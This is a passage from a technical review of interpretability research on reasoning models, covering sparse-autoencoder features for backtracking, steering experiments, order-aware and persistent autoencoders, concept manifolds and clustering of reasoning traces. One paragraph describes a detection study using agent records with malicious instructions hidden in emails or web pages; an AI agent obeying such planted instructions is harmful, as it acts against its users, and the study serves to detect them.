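Some candidate features barely responded to the inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples to these. They gave Gemini the tokens and passages on which a feature was most active, and it proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote five texts that fitted the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning passages that kept their meaning but changed their wording. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation on it exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning passages, and a paraphrase counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini could revise its attempts for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

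None of the 248 features tested this way in the main configurations qualified as genuine, nor did any of the 126 in the other configurations. One feature in a Gemma model was active on passages such as "First, I should consider the importance of consistency". It was also active on a description of someone stocking an office break room with coffee, which had the same "I first… Next, I…" structure. The feature was almost inactive on a problem about giving away stickers that Gemini had rewritten as a few plain statements about subtraction.

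A fall of more than 95% is strong evidence that the feature depends on how the text is written. But the paraphrases may have changed more than the wording. The original passage on stickers narrates someone working out which operation to use, while the paraphrase reports the solution. The arithmetic is the same, but the planning is gone, so a feature for planning should stop activating. Similarly, many of the texts that supposedly contain no reasoning describe someone planning a practical task, such as packing china or ironing a shirt. Ma and colleagues were looking for features of reasoning in general, so they classified features like this as confounds. A researcher looking for a feature of one kind of step, such as planning, might consider some of them successes.

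The search was also designed to find failures, not to measure how often they occur. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind and needed only three of each to succeed. It also made the final classification of each feature. A useful control would be to run the same procedure on features whose meaning is fairly uncontroversial, such as one that responds to French text. If those failed as well, the test would be too strict for its results to reveal much about reasoning. The average fall in activation over many paraphrases, written by people who didn't know what the feature responds to, would also be more informative than three successes.

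### Whether steering answers the criticism

The main argument for such features is that steering with them changes how a model reasons. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* reports that steering could increase or decrease backtracking, expressions of uncertainty and example testing in two distilled models. Galichin and colleagues steered with seven of their SAE features, one at a time, and report higher accuracy and longer traces.

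Their headline figures for accuracy and trace length come from different features, though. On AIME 2024, the largest gain in accuracy was from 53.3% to 66.7% (16 to 20 questions out of 30), and the feature responsible slightly shortened the traces, from 12,400 to 12,000 tokens. With the feature that lengthened traces most, to 14,700 tokens, the model answered one more question correctly than it did without steering. On MATH-500, the best accuracy and the longest traces also came from different features. The researchers had used MATH-500 to decide which features to test further, so the gains there are probably somewhat inflated. Still, if the improvement holds up on more questions, a feature that raises accuracy while shortening traces is hard to explain as merely making the model write "Wait" more often.

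Ma and colleagues reply that a feature that only detects a word could also change behaviour. Adding its direction to the activations might make the model write "Wait", and a reasoning model has learned to follow "Wait" with a check. The model would then carry out a real check even though the feature had only supplied the word "Wait".

Their steering study doesn't help decide between these explanations. They amplified the top three features in one Gemma model, each at a single strength. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The largest fall, 24 percentage points, is substantial, although the abstract describes the changes as minimal. Random guessing on the four-option questions would score 25%, so the most likely explanation for the lowest score is that steering damaged the output so badly that the model often gave no valid answer. Ma and colleagues don't regard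 steering as a reliable test of what a feature encodes.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested the explanation based on words more directly. They had the distilled Llama-8B model write traces and marked where it backtracked. They then ran its base model on the same traces and computed a direction by taking the average activation 8 to 13 tokens *before* the backtracking began and subtracting the average over the traces. Adding this direction at layer 10 reliably made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but had no such effect on the base model. Directions for deduction and for setting up a problem did much less, and random noise had some effect.

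Multiplying the direction by the matrix that turns activations into token scores did not give high scores to "wait" and "but". The direction therefore probably does not promote these words directly, but the model's 22 remaining layers could still turn it into a signal for "wait". Ward and colleagues also measured success by counting words, so their main result is direct evidence of more backtracking vocabulary but only indirect evidence of more backtracking. The direction was also a poor detector of backtracking. It was often active without backtracking, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it, which suggests that it is one of several influences.

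### A direction from stated confidence

Better evidence comes from a direction found without using cue words. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. They located every sentence in which a model proposed an answer, and had the model complete a sentence rating its confidence in that answer from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings to get a confidence direction.

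Adding the confidence direction just after a proposed answer lowered the probability that the next word was a backtracking word, such as "Wait" or "But", by 22 to 34 percentage points. Subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 percentage points. A second direction, made from the difference between a trace's final proposal and its earlier ones, separates stopping from backtracking. It had a similar effect on backtracking words but moved the stated confidence by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, while the confidence direction could raise the stated confidence by about 1 point or lower it by 3 to 5.

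A direction that only suppressed "Wait" should, like the second one, leave the stated confidence mostly unchanged. The confidence direction affects both the stated confidence and the use of "Wait", so it probably represents something more general than the choice of the next word.

The direction also affected more than the next word. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding it from the middle of a trace onwards, the models proposed an answer about four fewer times and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens. Subtracting it led to nearly five more proposals and about 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy changed little either way. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, which the models proposed about five to nine times, so much of what the direction controls may be rechecking that rarely changes the result. A model that writes "Wait" less often after an answer would also recheck less,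 so trace length alone can't show whether the direction tracks reasoning or its wording. The direction also came from labelled ratings, so its success doesn't show that an SAE would find it.

### Swapping features between two runs

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, copied feature strengths from one run of a model into another instead of steering. They gave the model a school mathematics problem twice, once after three worked examples and once alone. They encoded the activation at the last token of each prompt with an SAE, replaced some of the feature strengths in the run without examples with those from the run with examples, decoded the result and ran the remaining layers. If the copied features help the model solve the problem, the log-probability of the correct answer should rise.

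It did rise in Pythia-2.8B, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters. In Pythia-70M, with 70 million, the effect was unreliable and often negative. Chen and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompts create features that affect the answer, but only in the larger model. Two models are too few to show that size caused the difference, and both are small and were not trained to reason. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for larger models.

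A more serious limit is that the model wrote no reasoning in either run. It had only read worked examples, so the experiment tests the effect of those examples, which could help just by indicating that a number should come next. Copying features from the same examples followed by a different problem would test this. If that raised the probability of the correct answer by the same amount, the features would carry information about the format and not about the solution. The intervention was also at layer 2 of 32, where the features may mostly concern individual words.

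In the control that Chen and colleagues did run, copying randomly chosen features puzzlingly often helped more than copying those that differed most between the runs, with a gain of apparently 4.3 compared with 1.2. They infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. But they trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt, and features with the same number in different SAEs are generally unrelated. If they encoded each run with its own SAE, copying feature strengths by number would have mixed up unrelated directions. Repeating the experiment with a single SAE for both prompts would rule this out.

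### Dictionaries learned from whole steps

Ma and colleagues' results apply most directly to token-level features chosen by comparing reasoning text with other text. RISE and the hybrid model's taxonomy instead use SAEs trained on reasoning steps, without a comparison set of non-reasoning text. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* that token-level SAEs are poorly suited to information that belongs to a whole step, such as a change in the direction of the reasoning.

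Averages over a sentence may be less sensitive to single words. If a direction is active only on "Wait" in a sentence of 20 tokens, the average contains one-twentieth of its strength, while a direction active throughout the sentence keeps its full strength. But attention can carry the effect of "Wait" to every later token, so averaging may reduce that effect much less in practice. RISE doesn't average, and its choice of reflection features depends on labels that closely follow words such as "Wait".

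No published study appears to have applied token injection or paraphrasing to a dictionary learned from whole steps. To do so, researchers would collect many sets of sentences like the four at the start of this section, put each sentence in the same place in a trace, and compare the activation of a reflection feature across the four sentences in each set. They would need people to check that the sentences without "Wait" actually correct something. The test would take little compute, since the SAEs already exist and the model only has to process the sentences.

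A failure in that test would not rule out that the model represents correction through many features at once. Ma and colleagues accept this possibility, and also that a feature could respond partly to a word and partly to the reasoning. The first possibility could be tested by training a linear probe on all the feature strengths together and checking whether it recognises corrections both with and without "Wait". Their theorem suggests also probing the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, h − ĥ, because information removed by the sparsity penalty would be there and not in any of the features. A probe that recognised corrections from this remainder, but not from the features, would support their explanation of why SAEs miss them.

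Researchers can avoid cue words altogether by studying models that reason without text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks which answer such a model favours at each hidden step. It counts a reversal when one answer leads for at least three steps, another then leads for at least three, and the model gives the second as its final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases. An SAE feature that became active at these reversals couldn't be detecting the word "wait", because the model would not have written anything.

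## Decompositions that allow for order and curvature

The SAEs described so far assume that each activation can be decomposed without regard to the ones before it and that each feature is a single direction. Both assumptions suit reasoning traces poorly.

Step 7 of the 1-to-30 example, "25 − 5 = 20", takes its two numbers from steps 4 and 6, so only the subtraction and its result are new. The activation at step 7 may well contain all of this, but a standard SAE would list features for 25, 5, 20 and subtraction without distinguishing what the model had already established from what it had just worked out.

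The second assumption matters if the model represents numbers as points along a curve, as some models do. Correcting the total from 25 to 20 would then be a short move along that curve. But an SAE might have one feature for the region near 25 and another for the region near 20, so the correction would look like one concept being replaced by an unrelated one.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, state the first assumption formally. The SAE's training loss is a sum over all tokens. If we read its reconstruction error as a negative log-likelihood, its sparsity penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior, which is a belief about the feature strengths z before seeing any data. Penalties that add up correspond to probabilities that multiply:

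P(z(1), …, z(T)) = P(z(1)) · P(z(2)) · … · P(z(T)).

The SAE's prior treats feature strengths at different tokens as independent. It also assumes that the same number of features is active at every token, although Lubana and colleagues found that activations vary in more independent ways as a text goes on. These assumptions belong to the training objective, and a trained SAE can still have features that stay active for many tokens if this helps reconstruct the activations. But the objective does not reward the SAE for distinguishing new information from information carried over from earlier tokens.

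### Giving the decoder the earlier steps

The step-level sparse autoencoder (SSAE) by Yang and colleagues tries to make the sparse code hold only what a step adds. Its encoder is a small language model, initialised from Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B, that reads the question, the earlier steps and the new step. A ReLU layer turns its last activation into a code. The decoder is a second language model that receives the question, the earlier steps and the code, and has to write the new step. Training minimises

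−(1/L) Σ ln P(token i | earlier steps, code, previous tokens of the step) + λ · (sum of the code's strengths),

where L is the number of tokens in the step. A controller raises λ when the sum of strengths is above a target and lowers it when the sum is below.

At step 7, the decoder already has access to the 25 and the 5, so the code only has to convey something like "subtract the second count from the total". Storing the numbers again would raise the penalty for no benefit.

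To find out what the codes contain, Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on them to predict whether a step was correct and whether it was logical, meaning that it followed from the earlier steps even if it was wrong. They used ordinary SAEs on single tokens for comparison. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

| Input to the classifier | Correctness, GSM8K | Correctness, MATH-500 | Logicality, MATH-500 |
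|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commoner label) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% |
| Token SAE, last token | 72.4% | 86.8% | 60.6% |
| Token SAE, all tokens combined | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% |
| SSAE from Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% |
| SSAE from Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% |

The SSAE does clearly better on logicality, which fits its design, since whether a step follows depends on the steps before it. Results on correctness are mixed, and the token SAEs narrowly win on MATH-500. GPT-4o-mini produced the MATH-500 labels, so those columns measure agreement with that model's judgement.

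The codes also predict a step's length and first word almost perfectly, as we should expect of codes meant to help a decoder write the step.

The SSAE's encoder reads the finished step, so the experiment can't support Yang and colleagues' inference that language models at least partly know whether a step is correct while they generate it. The SSAE also reconstructs text, specifically worked solutions from mathematics and programming datasets, rather than decomposing the activations of the model that wrote the step. The classifiers, which the paper sometimes calls linear, were three-layer neural networks, so some of the computation needed to judge a step may have happened there. Training the same small language model to judge steps directly, without a sparse code, would show how much the code contributes.

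Sparse codes did better than the dense encoder activation they are calculated from (82.7% against 74.5% for correctness on MATH-500 with Qwen). The codes can't contain information that the activation lacks, so the sparse layer must have made the information easier for the classifier to use. The codes aren't very sparse, though. On average, 29% of the entries are active in the Qwen version and 16% in the Llama version.

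The researchers used a swap test to check whether the codes also carry background from the earlier steps. They took the code of a step from one problem and had the decoder use it to write a step in the context of another problem. Language models then scored how independent the new text was of the first problem's background, and the averages were at least 4.9 out of 5. But the researchers instructed these judges to give incoherent text a high score if it didn't repeat the background. An empty code would pass this test, so the scores are evidence that little background leaks through, but not that the code keeps the reasoning.

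### Splitting an activation into old and new

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that Lubana and colleagues propose, does work on a model's own activations. It writes each activation as a predictable part plus a novel part, using one dictionary D for both:

x(t) = D z_p(t) + D z_n(t)

z_p(t) = attention from x(t) to the encoded activations x(1), …, x(t − 1)

z_n(t) = top-k [ Dᵀ( x(t) − D z_p(t) ) ]

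The attention layer builds the predictable code z_p as a weighted average over the encoded past. The method subtracts D z_p from the activation and passes the remainder to a standard sparse encoder. Training minimises the squared error of the whole reconstruction and requires only the novel code z_n to be sparse.

At step 7, the attention layer could take the 25 from step 4 and the 5 from step 6, leaving the subtraction and the 20 for the novel code. A rule that used only the previous activation would have more trouble recovering both numbers. However, the method uses the current activation to choose which earlier ones to average, so the "predictable" part, z_p, is not actually a forecast. The same is true of regime labels inferred in hindsight.

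The researchers trained Temporal Feature Analysis and several standard SAEs on a billion tokens of general text, using activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. All reconstructed the activations about equally well. On web text, for instance, Temporal Feature Analysis and the best SAE both explained 79% of the variance. The predictable part made up 74% to 80% of the reconstruction's size but by itself explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the novel part explained about 65%. One likely reason for this gap is that activations share a large average component, which can be predicted from any earlier activation and adds a lot of length but no variance.

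They then split each sequence of activations into slow and fast changes with equal energy, and measured how similar the codes were to each part, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Code | Similarity to slow changes | Similarity to fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The predictable code also tracked the events of a story better. In 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear event boundaries, two tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than two tokens from different events. Standard SAE codes had low similarity in both cases, and in the stories the researchers examined closely, these codes mostly grouped tokens by the word itself. Only the predictable code treated sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is unexpectedly the verb, consistently with unambiguous versions of them.

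Averaging alone would produce some of this correlation between adjacent tokens. Even if the codes at different tokens were unrelated, averages over the last 20 tokens would have a correlation of 0.95 from one token to the next, because they share 19 of their 20 terms. The main comparisons are with SAEs that process one token at a time, and a running average of those SAEs' codes would be a stricter baseline.

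A similar problem seems to affect an experiment in which the model could not rely on prior knowledge. The researchers assigned words to the nodes of a small graph and gave the model a random walk over it, written as a list of words. The predictable codes reproduced the graph's layout clearly, and the other codes did so only partly. Averaging could explain this, because a random walk only moves between neighbours, so an average over recent words automatically mixes each word with its neighbours. But the researchers also replaced the model's last activation with one built from the code for another node. This moved the model's next-word predictions to the new node's neighbours for four of the nine nodes with the predictable codes, and for none with the other codes. This is better evidence that the predictable part contains something the model uses, although the replacement failed for most nodes.

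The choice of layer also matters. In a Llama model, the split broke down at layer 26, about four-fifths of the way through, where the novel part dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context in favour of predicting the next token. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found a similar pattern in another transformer, where codes for completed parts of a sequence persisted in layers 3 and 4 but had mostly gone by layer 5, and many activations in layer 5 were organised around what comes next. If that holds for reasoning models, an order-aware method would find little in the final layer, where RISE applied its steering.

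### Learning how long each feature lasts

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let every feature learn its own duration instead of fixing both halves of that split in advance. They first checked whether features in standard SAEs have any duration to learn. After a feature became active, they measured how far the activation τ tokens later still pointed along that feature's direction, compared with its usual level. They did this for natural documents and for a control made of sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence intact but removes the connection between sentences.

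The signal faded roughly as τ^(−0.32) in natural documents and about as τ^(−0.9) in the control, so the signal at a distance of 64 tokens would be 26% of its one-token value in a natural document and about 2% in the control. Features therefore last longer when the text stays on one subject, even though the SAE was not trained to make them do so.

In a second experiment, they added the feature strengths from τ tokens earlier, each multiplied by a fitted weight, to the SAE's reconstruction of the current activation. With a lag of one token, this removed 0.6% to 0.9% of the remaining error in Pythia-160M and about 0.4% in Gemma-2-2B. When they fitted the weights to strengths from shuffled text instead, keeping the same targets, the error didn't fall at all, so the small gain comes from the real context. But this control is weaker than the first because it removes the neighbouring words along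 with the rest of the document. At a lag of one, the gain could come entirely from adjacent words. It is harder for adjacent words to explain the 0.1% to 0.2% gain at a lag of 32 tokens in Pythia.

A Persistent SAE builds this memory into the features. If a(t) is a feature's ordinary sparse strength at token t, its state is

s(t) = λ s(t − 1) + (1 − λ) a(t),

and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the states of all the features. (This λ is a separate number for each feature and has nothing to do with the sparsity penalty.) With λ near 0, the state is just the current strength. With λ = 0.9, it halves about every 6.6 tokens after the feature stops being active. Training raises a feature's λ if remembering helps to reconstruct later activations and lowers it otherwise.

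The resulting SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as standard ones (both explained 73% of the variance in Gemma). Most features were fast and tended to respond to specific strings, such as "U.S. Pat. No.". The slowest 1% responded to broad subjects, such as cosmology. The researchers also joined exam questions from different subjects into one text. A probe using the slowest features recognised the current subject nearly as well as one using features they had chosen with the subject labels.

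The slow features are only relatively slow. Among those printed as examples, the highest λ is 0.918 in Gemma and 0.703 in Pythia, so the state halves in about eight tokens in Gemma and two in Pythia. Step 7 begins roughly 20 tokens after the 25 in step 4. By then, the Gemma feature would keep 18% of its state, and the Pythia feature less than 0.1%. Some unprinted features may last longer, but training used sequences of only 256 tokens, which limits how much long-range memory the SAE could learn.

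In the paper's longest-range test, Luo and colleagues had Gemma read records of an AI agent's work, some of which contained a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page. They trained probes at the end of the suspicious passage and applied them up to 350 tokens later. The performance of probes on fast features and standard SAEs fell towards chance, while probes on slow features kept more of the signal. A feature with a λ of 0.918 would retain almost nothing after 350 tokens, so any signal from such a feature must come from it becoming active again. The researchers mention both reactivation and the carried state as possible explanations. Comparing the states with the token-by-token strengths of the same slow features would distinguish between them.

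It is also unclear whether duration is the right property for reasoning. The 25 matters at step 4 and again at step 7, but the model may not need it at step 6. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) observes that features for concepts often become active at scattered positions instead of changing smoothly, and therefore trains its SAE on the average over a whole passage. A feature that fades steadily represents a topic better than it represents a result the model stores and looks up later. The attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis suits such results better, but in Luo and colleagues' version it has about a billion parameters, compared with the 16,384 that a Persistent SAE adds, and it explained less of the variance in Gemma (62% against 73%). They trained it on half as many tokens as its inventors did, which may be part of the reason.

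### A circle covered by several features

Knowing the order of the activations doesn't help with curvature. Suppose a model stores the day of the week as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has learned four directions in the plane of that circle, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The SAE rebuilds a point at 30° as 0.87 times the first direction plus 0.5 times the second. Feature strengths can't be negative, so it rebuilds a point at 120° as 0.87 times the second plus 0.5 times the third. Two features are enough to reconstruct any point on the circle exactly, but each quarter of the circle uses a different pair.

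None of the four features represents "day of the week". A trace that counts steadily through the days would follow a single rotation rule, but its feature strengths would appear to go through four phases. Someone who fitted a switching model to those strengths could mistake the boundaries between quarters of the circle for regime changes.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can cover a curved shape:

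- In **capture**, a small fixed group of features covers the whole shape and works like a set of coordinates.
- In **shattering**, each feature covers its own region and hardly overlaps with the rest, like seven features for the seven days.
- In **dilution**, many features overlap, and no small group accounts for the shape.

On artificial data made from circles, spheres, spirals and other known shapes, allowing too few features per activation led to shattering, allowing too many led to dilution, and intermediate numbers led to capture. The researchers then trained five types of SAE on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution. Rebuilding a shape well took many more features than the shape had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features for the last digit, each active on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

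The curves seem to affect the model's predictions. Moving activations gradually from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday changed the predictions smoothly. A curved shape would also explain why the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found covered much the same subspace in every run, since many different sets of straight directions can approximate one curve equally well.

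To find the curves without labels, Bhalla and colleagues regroup the features after training:

1. They run the SAE on many activations and record only whether each feature is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1).
2. They fit an Ising model, originally a model of magnets, in which the probability of a pattern is proportional to exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ b_i s_i ). The number b_i accounts for how often feature i is on. The coupling J_ij measures how strongly features i and j depend on each other once the model has accounted for all the others.
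3. They group features with strong couplings, whether positive or negative.
4. They project the activations onto the directions in each group and examine the shape.

The negative couplings are needed because features that each cover part of a circle are rarely on together. Seven weekday features would have strongly negative couplings with each other, while a method that looked for similar directions would miss the link between days on opposite sides of the circle. In a small comparison using three features each for days, colours and temperature, the couplings clearly recovered the three groups, but the similarity of the directions did not. Measuring how often one feature was on when another was on worked about as well as the couplings.

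Mutual exclusion doesn't guarantee a curve. Features for French, German and Japanese text, for example, would exclude one another without lying on any meaningful circle, so someone still has to judge the shape in the last step. The pipeline found shapes the researchers already knew about, for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery unreliable because many features respond to several things at once. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, where much of the team works, presents it as a stopgap until new architectures can look for curved shapes directly.

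These experiments used SAEs trained on general text, and the main results don't include reasoning traces. In a trace, the model's confidence in its answer is an obvious first candidate for curved structure. Cheng and colleagues treated confidence as a single direction, but a scale from 0 to 9 could just as well lie on a curve. The shape for scientific uncertainty concerns a related but different property, since a text can describe an imprecise measurement without the model doubting its own answer.

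### How close the tests come to long reasoning traces

The evidence for Temporal Feature Analysis comes from stories, single sentences, graph walks and chats. The evidence for Persistent SAEs is a little closer to chain-of-thought reasoning, because it includes agent records with several actions over hundreds of tokens. However, the model that produced the activations was only reading those records.

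The SSAE is the only one of these methods designed for reasoning, and it has barely been tested on long traces. Yang and colleagues used the correctness classifier to weight votes among 16 answers from the distilled 32-billion-parameter version of R1. The weighted vote got 27 of 30 questions right on AIME 2024, against 26 for an ordinary vote, and made no difference on AIME 2025 or MATH-500. This experiment tests how well the classifier judges answers and gives little evidence about whether the features describe the model's reasoning.

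A related method, the Temporal SAE, reserves some features for high-level content and trains them to have similar strengths on nearby tokens and different strengths on unrelated texts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used it to follow reasoning features during reinforcement learning with checkable answers, on the grounds that reasoning extends over many tokens. The features' stability across nearby tokens comes partly from the training objective, as with the encoder that Harrasse and colleagues trained to place neighbouring steps together. Luo and colleagues found that the reserved features of their Temporal SAEs didn't clearly last longer than the others.

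Researchers could test all the order-aware methods directly by changing the total in step 4 from 25 to 26, letting step 7 read "26 − 5 = 21", and comparing the codes for the two versions. The SSAE's code should barely change, because the operation is the same. In Temporal Feature Analysis, the change from 25 to 26 should appear in the predictable part, and only the new result should appear in the novel part. Repeating the test with dozens of unrelated sentences between steps 4 and 7 would show whether a method can follow a result across a long trace or only across a few lines.

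## Recurring patterns found in the text of many traces

Probes and sparse autoencoders need a model's activations, which outsiders can record only if the developer has released the weights. The text of a trace is often easier to get, and researchers can look for patterns across thousands of traces.

A single trace is a poor sample of how a model reasons, because the model can take different routes on the same prompt. On the 1-to-30 question, another trace might list the numbers one by one, or count the 10 integers divisible by neither 2 nor 3 and subtract them from 30. A route that appears in 1% of a model's traces has an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 20, but is almost certain to appear in a sample of 1,000. Bogdan and colleagues and *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) resample within one trace to measure the effect of one sentence on one route, while the methods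 below compare whole routes.

### A graph of 1,000 traces

Global chain-of-thought analysis starts with 1,000 traces by one model on one prompt. Many of their sentences say the same thing in slightly different words, such as "1+2=3" and "2+1=3". Semantic step clustering, the first of its two methods, groups these sentences in three stages:

1. Handwritten rules cut each trace into chunks that contain one idea each.
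2. An embedding model turns every chunk into a vector. Each chunk starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges the most similar clusters. It stops when any further merge would put two chunks with a cosine below 0.75 in the same cluster.
3. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether the remaining clusters that are fairly similar on average mean the same thing. The program then merges groups of clusters in which at least half of the possible pairs got a "yes".

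Each cluster becomes a node, and each trace becomes a walk from node to node. An arrow means only that one step came directly after another in some trace, whereas in a dependency graph it would mean that the second step used the first.

The rule in the second stage prevents semantic drift, which spoiled an earlier version of the method. That version merged any two chunks that were similar enough, so a chain of small differences could join unrelated ideas. For example, if three chunks have vectors at 0°, 40° and 80°, neighbouring chunks have a cosine of 0.77, which passes the threshold, but the first and last have a cosine of only 0.17. The earlier version would have put all three in one cluster. The current version checks every pair in a cluster, so it merges two of them and leaves the third out.

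Sentences with similar wording can differ in important ways. "The sum is 25" and "The sum is 20" may well have very similar vectors, although one is a mistake and the other is the correct answer. The developers read some of the clusters and found that most made sense, with occasional bad ones.

On six test puzzles, the average trace had 316 tokens and passed through 33 nodes. Each graph took up about 29 kilobytes, 35 times less than the traces. The 29 kilobytes may not include everything the method uses, because the prediction test below needs the order of the nodes in all 1,000 traces. Those traces contain about 33,000 node visits, so 29 kilobytes would allow less than one byte for each. An ordinary file-compression program would also shrink 1,000 similar texts considerably, so the ratio is weak evidence that the graph captures the reasoning.

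### Predicting the answer from part of a trace

The developers therefore tested whether the graph could predict where an unfinished trace would lead. They cut off about 100 traces at random points and had the model finish each one 150 times. For each trace, they used the graph to predict the share of the 150 answers that were correct.

To make a prediction, the program converts the unfinished trace into a sequence of nodes and looks for stretches of the 1,000 stored traces that pass through the same nodes in the same order. Every matching node v adds 1 − H(v) to a stored trace's score, where

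H(v) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and p is the share of traces through v that end in the correct answer. The prediction is the share of correct answers among the 20 traces with the highest scores, weighted by score.

In the 1-to-30 example, traces that end in 20 and traces that end in 25 might be equally likely to contain "There are 15 multiples of 2". Then p is 0.5, H is 1 and the node adds nothing. If 95% of the traces containing "Wait, that counts 6 twice" end in 20, that node adds 0.71.

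Averaged over the six puzzles, the graph had the lowest error of the methods tested. It did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model, when Gemini could read 20 of the traces. It did considerably better than Gemini without any traces, and better than three methods that compared the text directly without clustering it. Beating these four methods shows little, though, because they all did worse than always guessing 50%.

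A guess of 50% is never off by more than 50 percentage points, while a confident prediction can be off by 100. A tougher baseline would be the model's overall accuracy on the puzzle, calculated from the 1,000 traces. If 80% of the unfinished traces always lead to the right answer and 20% never do, guessing 50% every time gives a root-mean-square error of 0.5, and guessing 80% every time gives 0.4.

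The comparison with Gemini also favours the graph in two ways. First, the prompt told Gemini to treat the 20 traces as background and not as a statistical sample, whereas the graph does use its traces as a statistical sample. Second, the unfinished traces came from the same 1,000 that the graph searches. Unless the developers removed the completed version of each trace from the search, it would match perfectly and its outcome would count towards the prediction. However, giving Gemini all 1,000 traces, which cost about $280, didn't help in the one puzzle where the developers tried it.

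Splitting traces into sentences instead of chunks made the predictions only slightly worse, which is reassuring because there is little agreement on where a step begins. But the traces were short and came from puzzles, and the method requires a new graph for every prompt.

That restriction has the advantage that problem difficulty is the same for every trace in the graph. *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) instead clusters sentences from all its traces together and gives each cluster a correctness rate, the share of its sentences that come from traces with the right answer. A cluster can therefore have a low rate just because its sentences are common on hard problems. Both methods also give a correct step a lower score if its trace goes wrong elsewhere.

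### Clustering by strategy

The second method, algorithmic step clustering, looks for strategies instead of individual statements. A language model reads about 100 of the 1,000 traces and lists the strategies it finds, with keywords for each. A simple program then searches all the traces for the keywords and labels the text between them. Each strategy has to last at least a couple of sentences, so a passing mention doesn't count as a switch.

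There were two main strategies for Bogdan and colleagues' question about the binary digits of a base-16 number. One converts the number to decimal and compares it with powers of two. The other assigns four binary digits to each base-16 digit and removes the leading zero. Many traces alternated between the two, and one switched four times. The developers took the number of switches as a sign that the model was checking one method against the other. This number is more informative than whether a trace returns to an earlier strategy, because with only two strategies, any trace that switches twice must return to one.

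They also tried the method on questions whose structure they knew. One prompt described a software bug with two possible causes, each with its own follow-up tests. The graph was a tree. It had no arrows between tests for different causes, but some arrows led from a test back to the other cause, where the model had reconsidered. Another question had several solutions that all pass through the same key fact, and the routes converged in its graph.

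These graphs show branching and merging between strategies across many traces, even where each trace follows a single path. But they depend on keywords, so a model that discusses converting to decimal for three sentences before rejecting the idea would still count as having used it.

### Seven kinds of sentence opening

A graph for one prompt can't show whether different models reason in similar ways. *ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) looked for patterns in 44,662 traces by 12 reasoning models on eight benchmarks, using only the first three words of each sentence. It kept openings that appeared in at least 100 traces and three benchmarks, and whose words were all among the 2,000 most common in the traces. The last rule removes openings about a particular subject, such as "the double bond".

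They embedded the 5,464 openings that qualified and sorted them into seven clusters with k-means. They call these clusters operators.

| Operator | Typical openings |
|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me verify" |
| Grounding | "the question is", "looking at" |
| Constraining | "we need to", "so we need" |
| Inferring | "so the answer", "thus final answer" |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" |
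| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps", "so perhaps" |
| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no" |

Each operator covers all the text from one qualifying opening to the next. In the 1-to-30 example, if "Wait" started a backtracking passage at step 5 and steps 6 and 7 had no qualifying opening, the count in step 6 and the subtraction in step 7 would also be labelled as backtracking.

Lee, Queen and Zou chose seven clusters because this number gave the best agreement with a language model's own labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 with seven clusters, 0.65 with nine and 0.60 with six. These differences are small, so they give little reason to prefer seven clusters over six or nine.

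### Operations or style

Three language models then read the name, description and typical openings of each operator, and assigned passages to operators with 70% to 76% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. But the passages began with openings similar to the listed ones, so the models could have done well just by matching words. A better test would delete the opening of each passage and ask the models to identify the operator from the rest.

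The labels might not do as well. In the paper's example trace about the roots of a polynomial, "Therefore, the possible integer roots are the factors of −14" counts as hypothesizing, although it draws a conclusion. A restatement of the problem counts as inferring, apparently because it begins with "Okay, so I".

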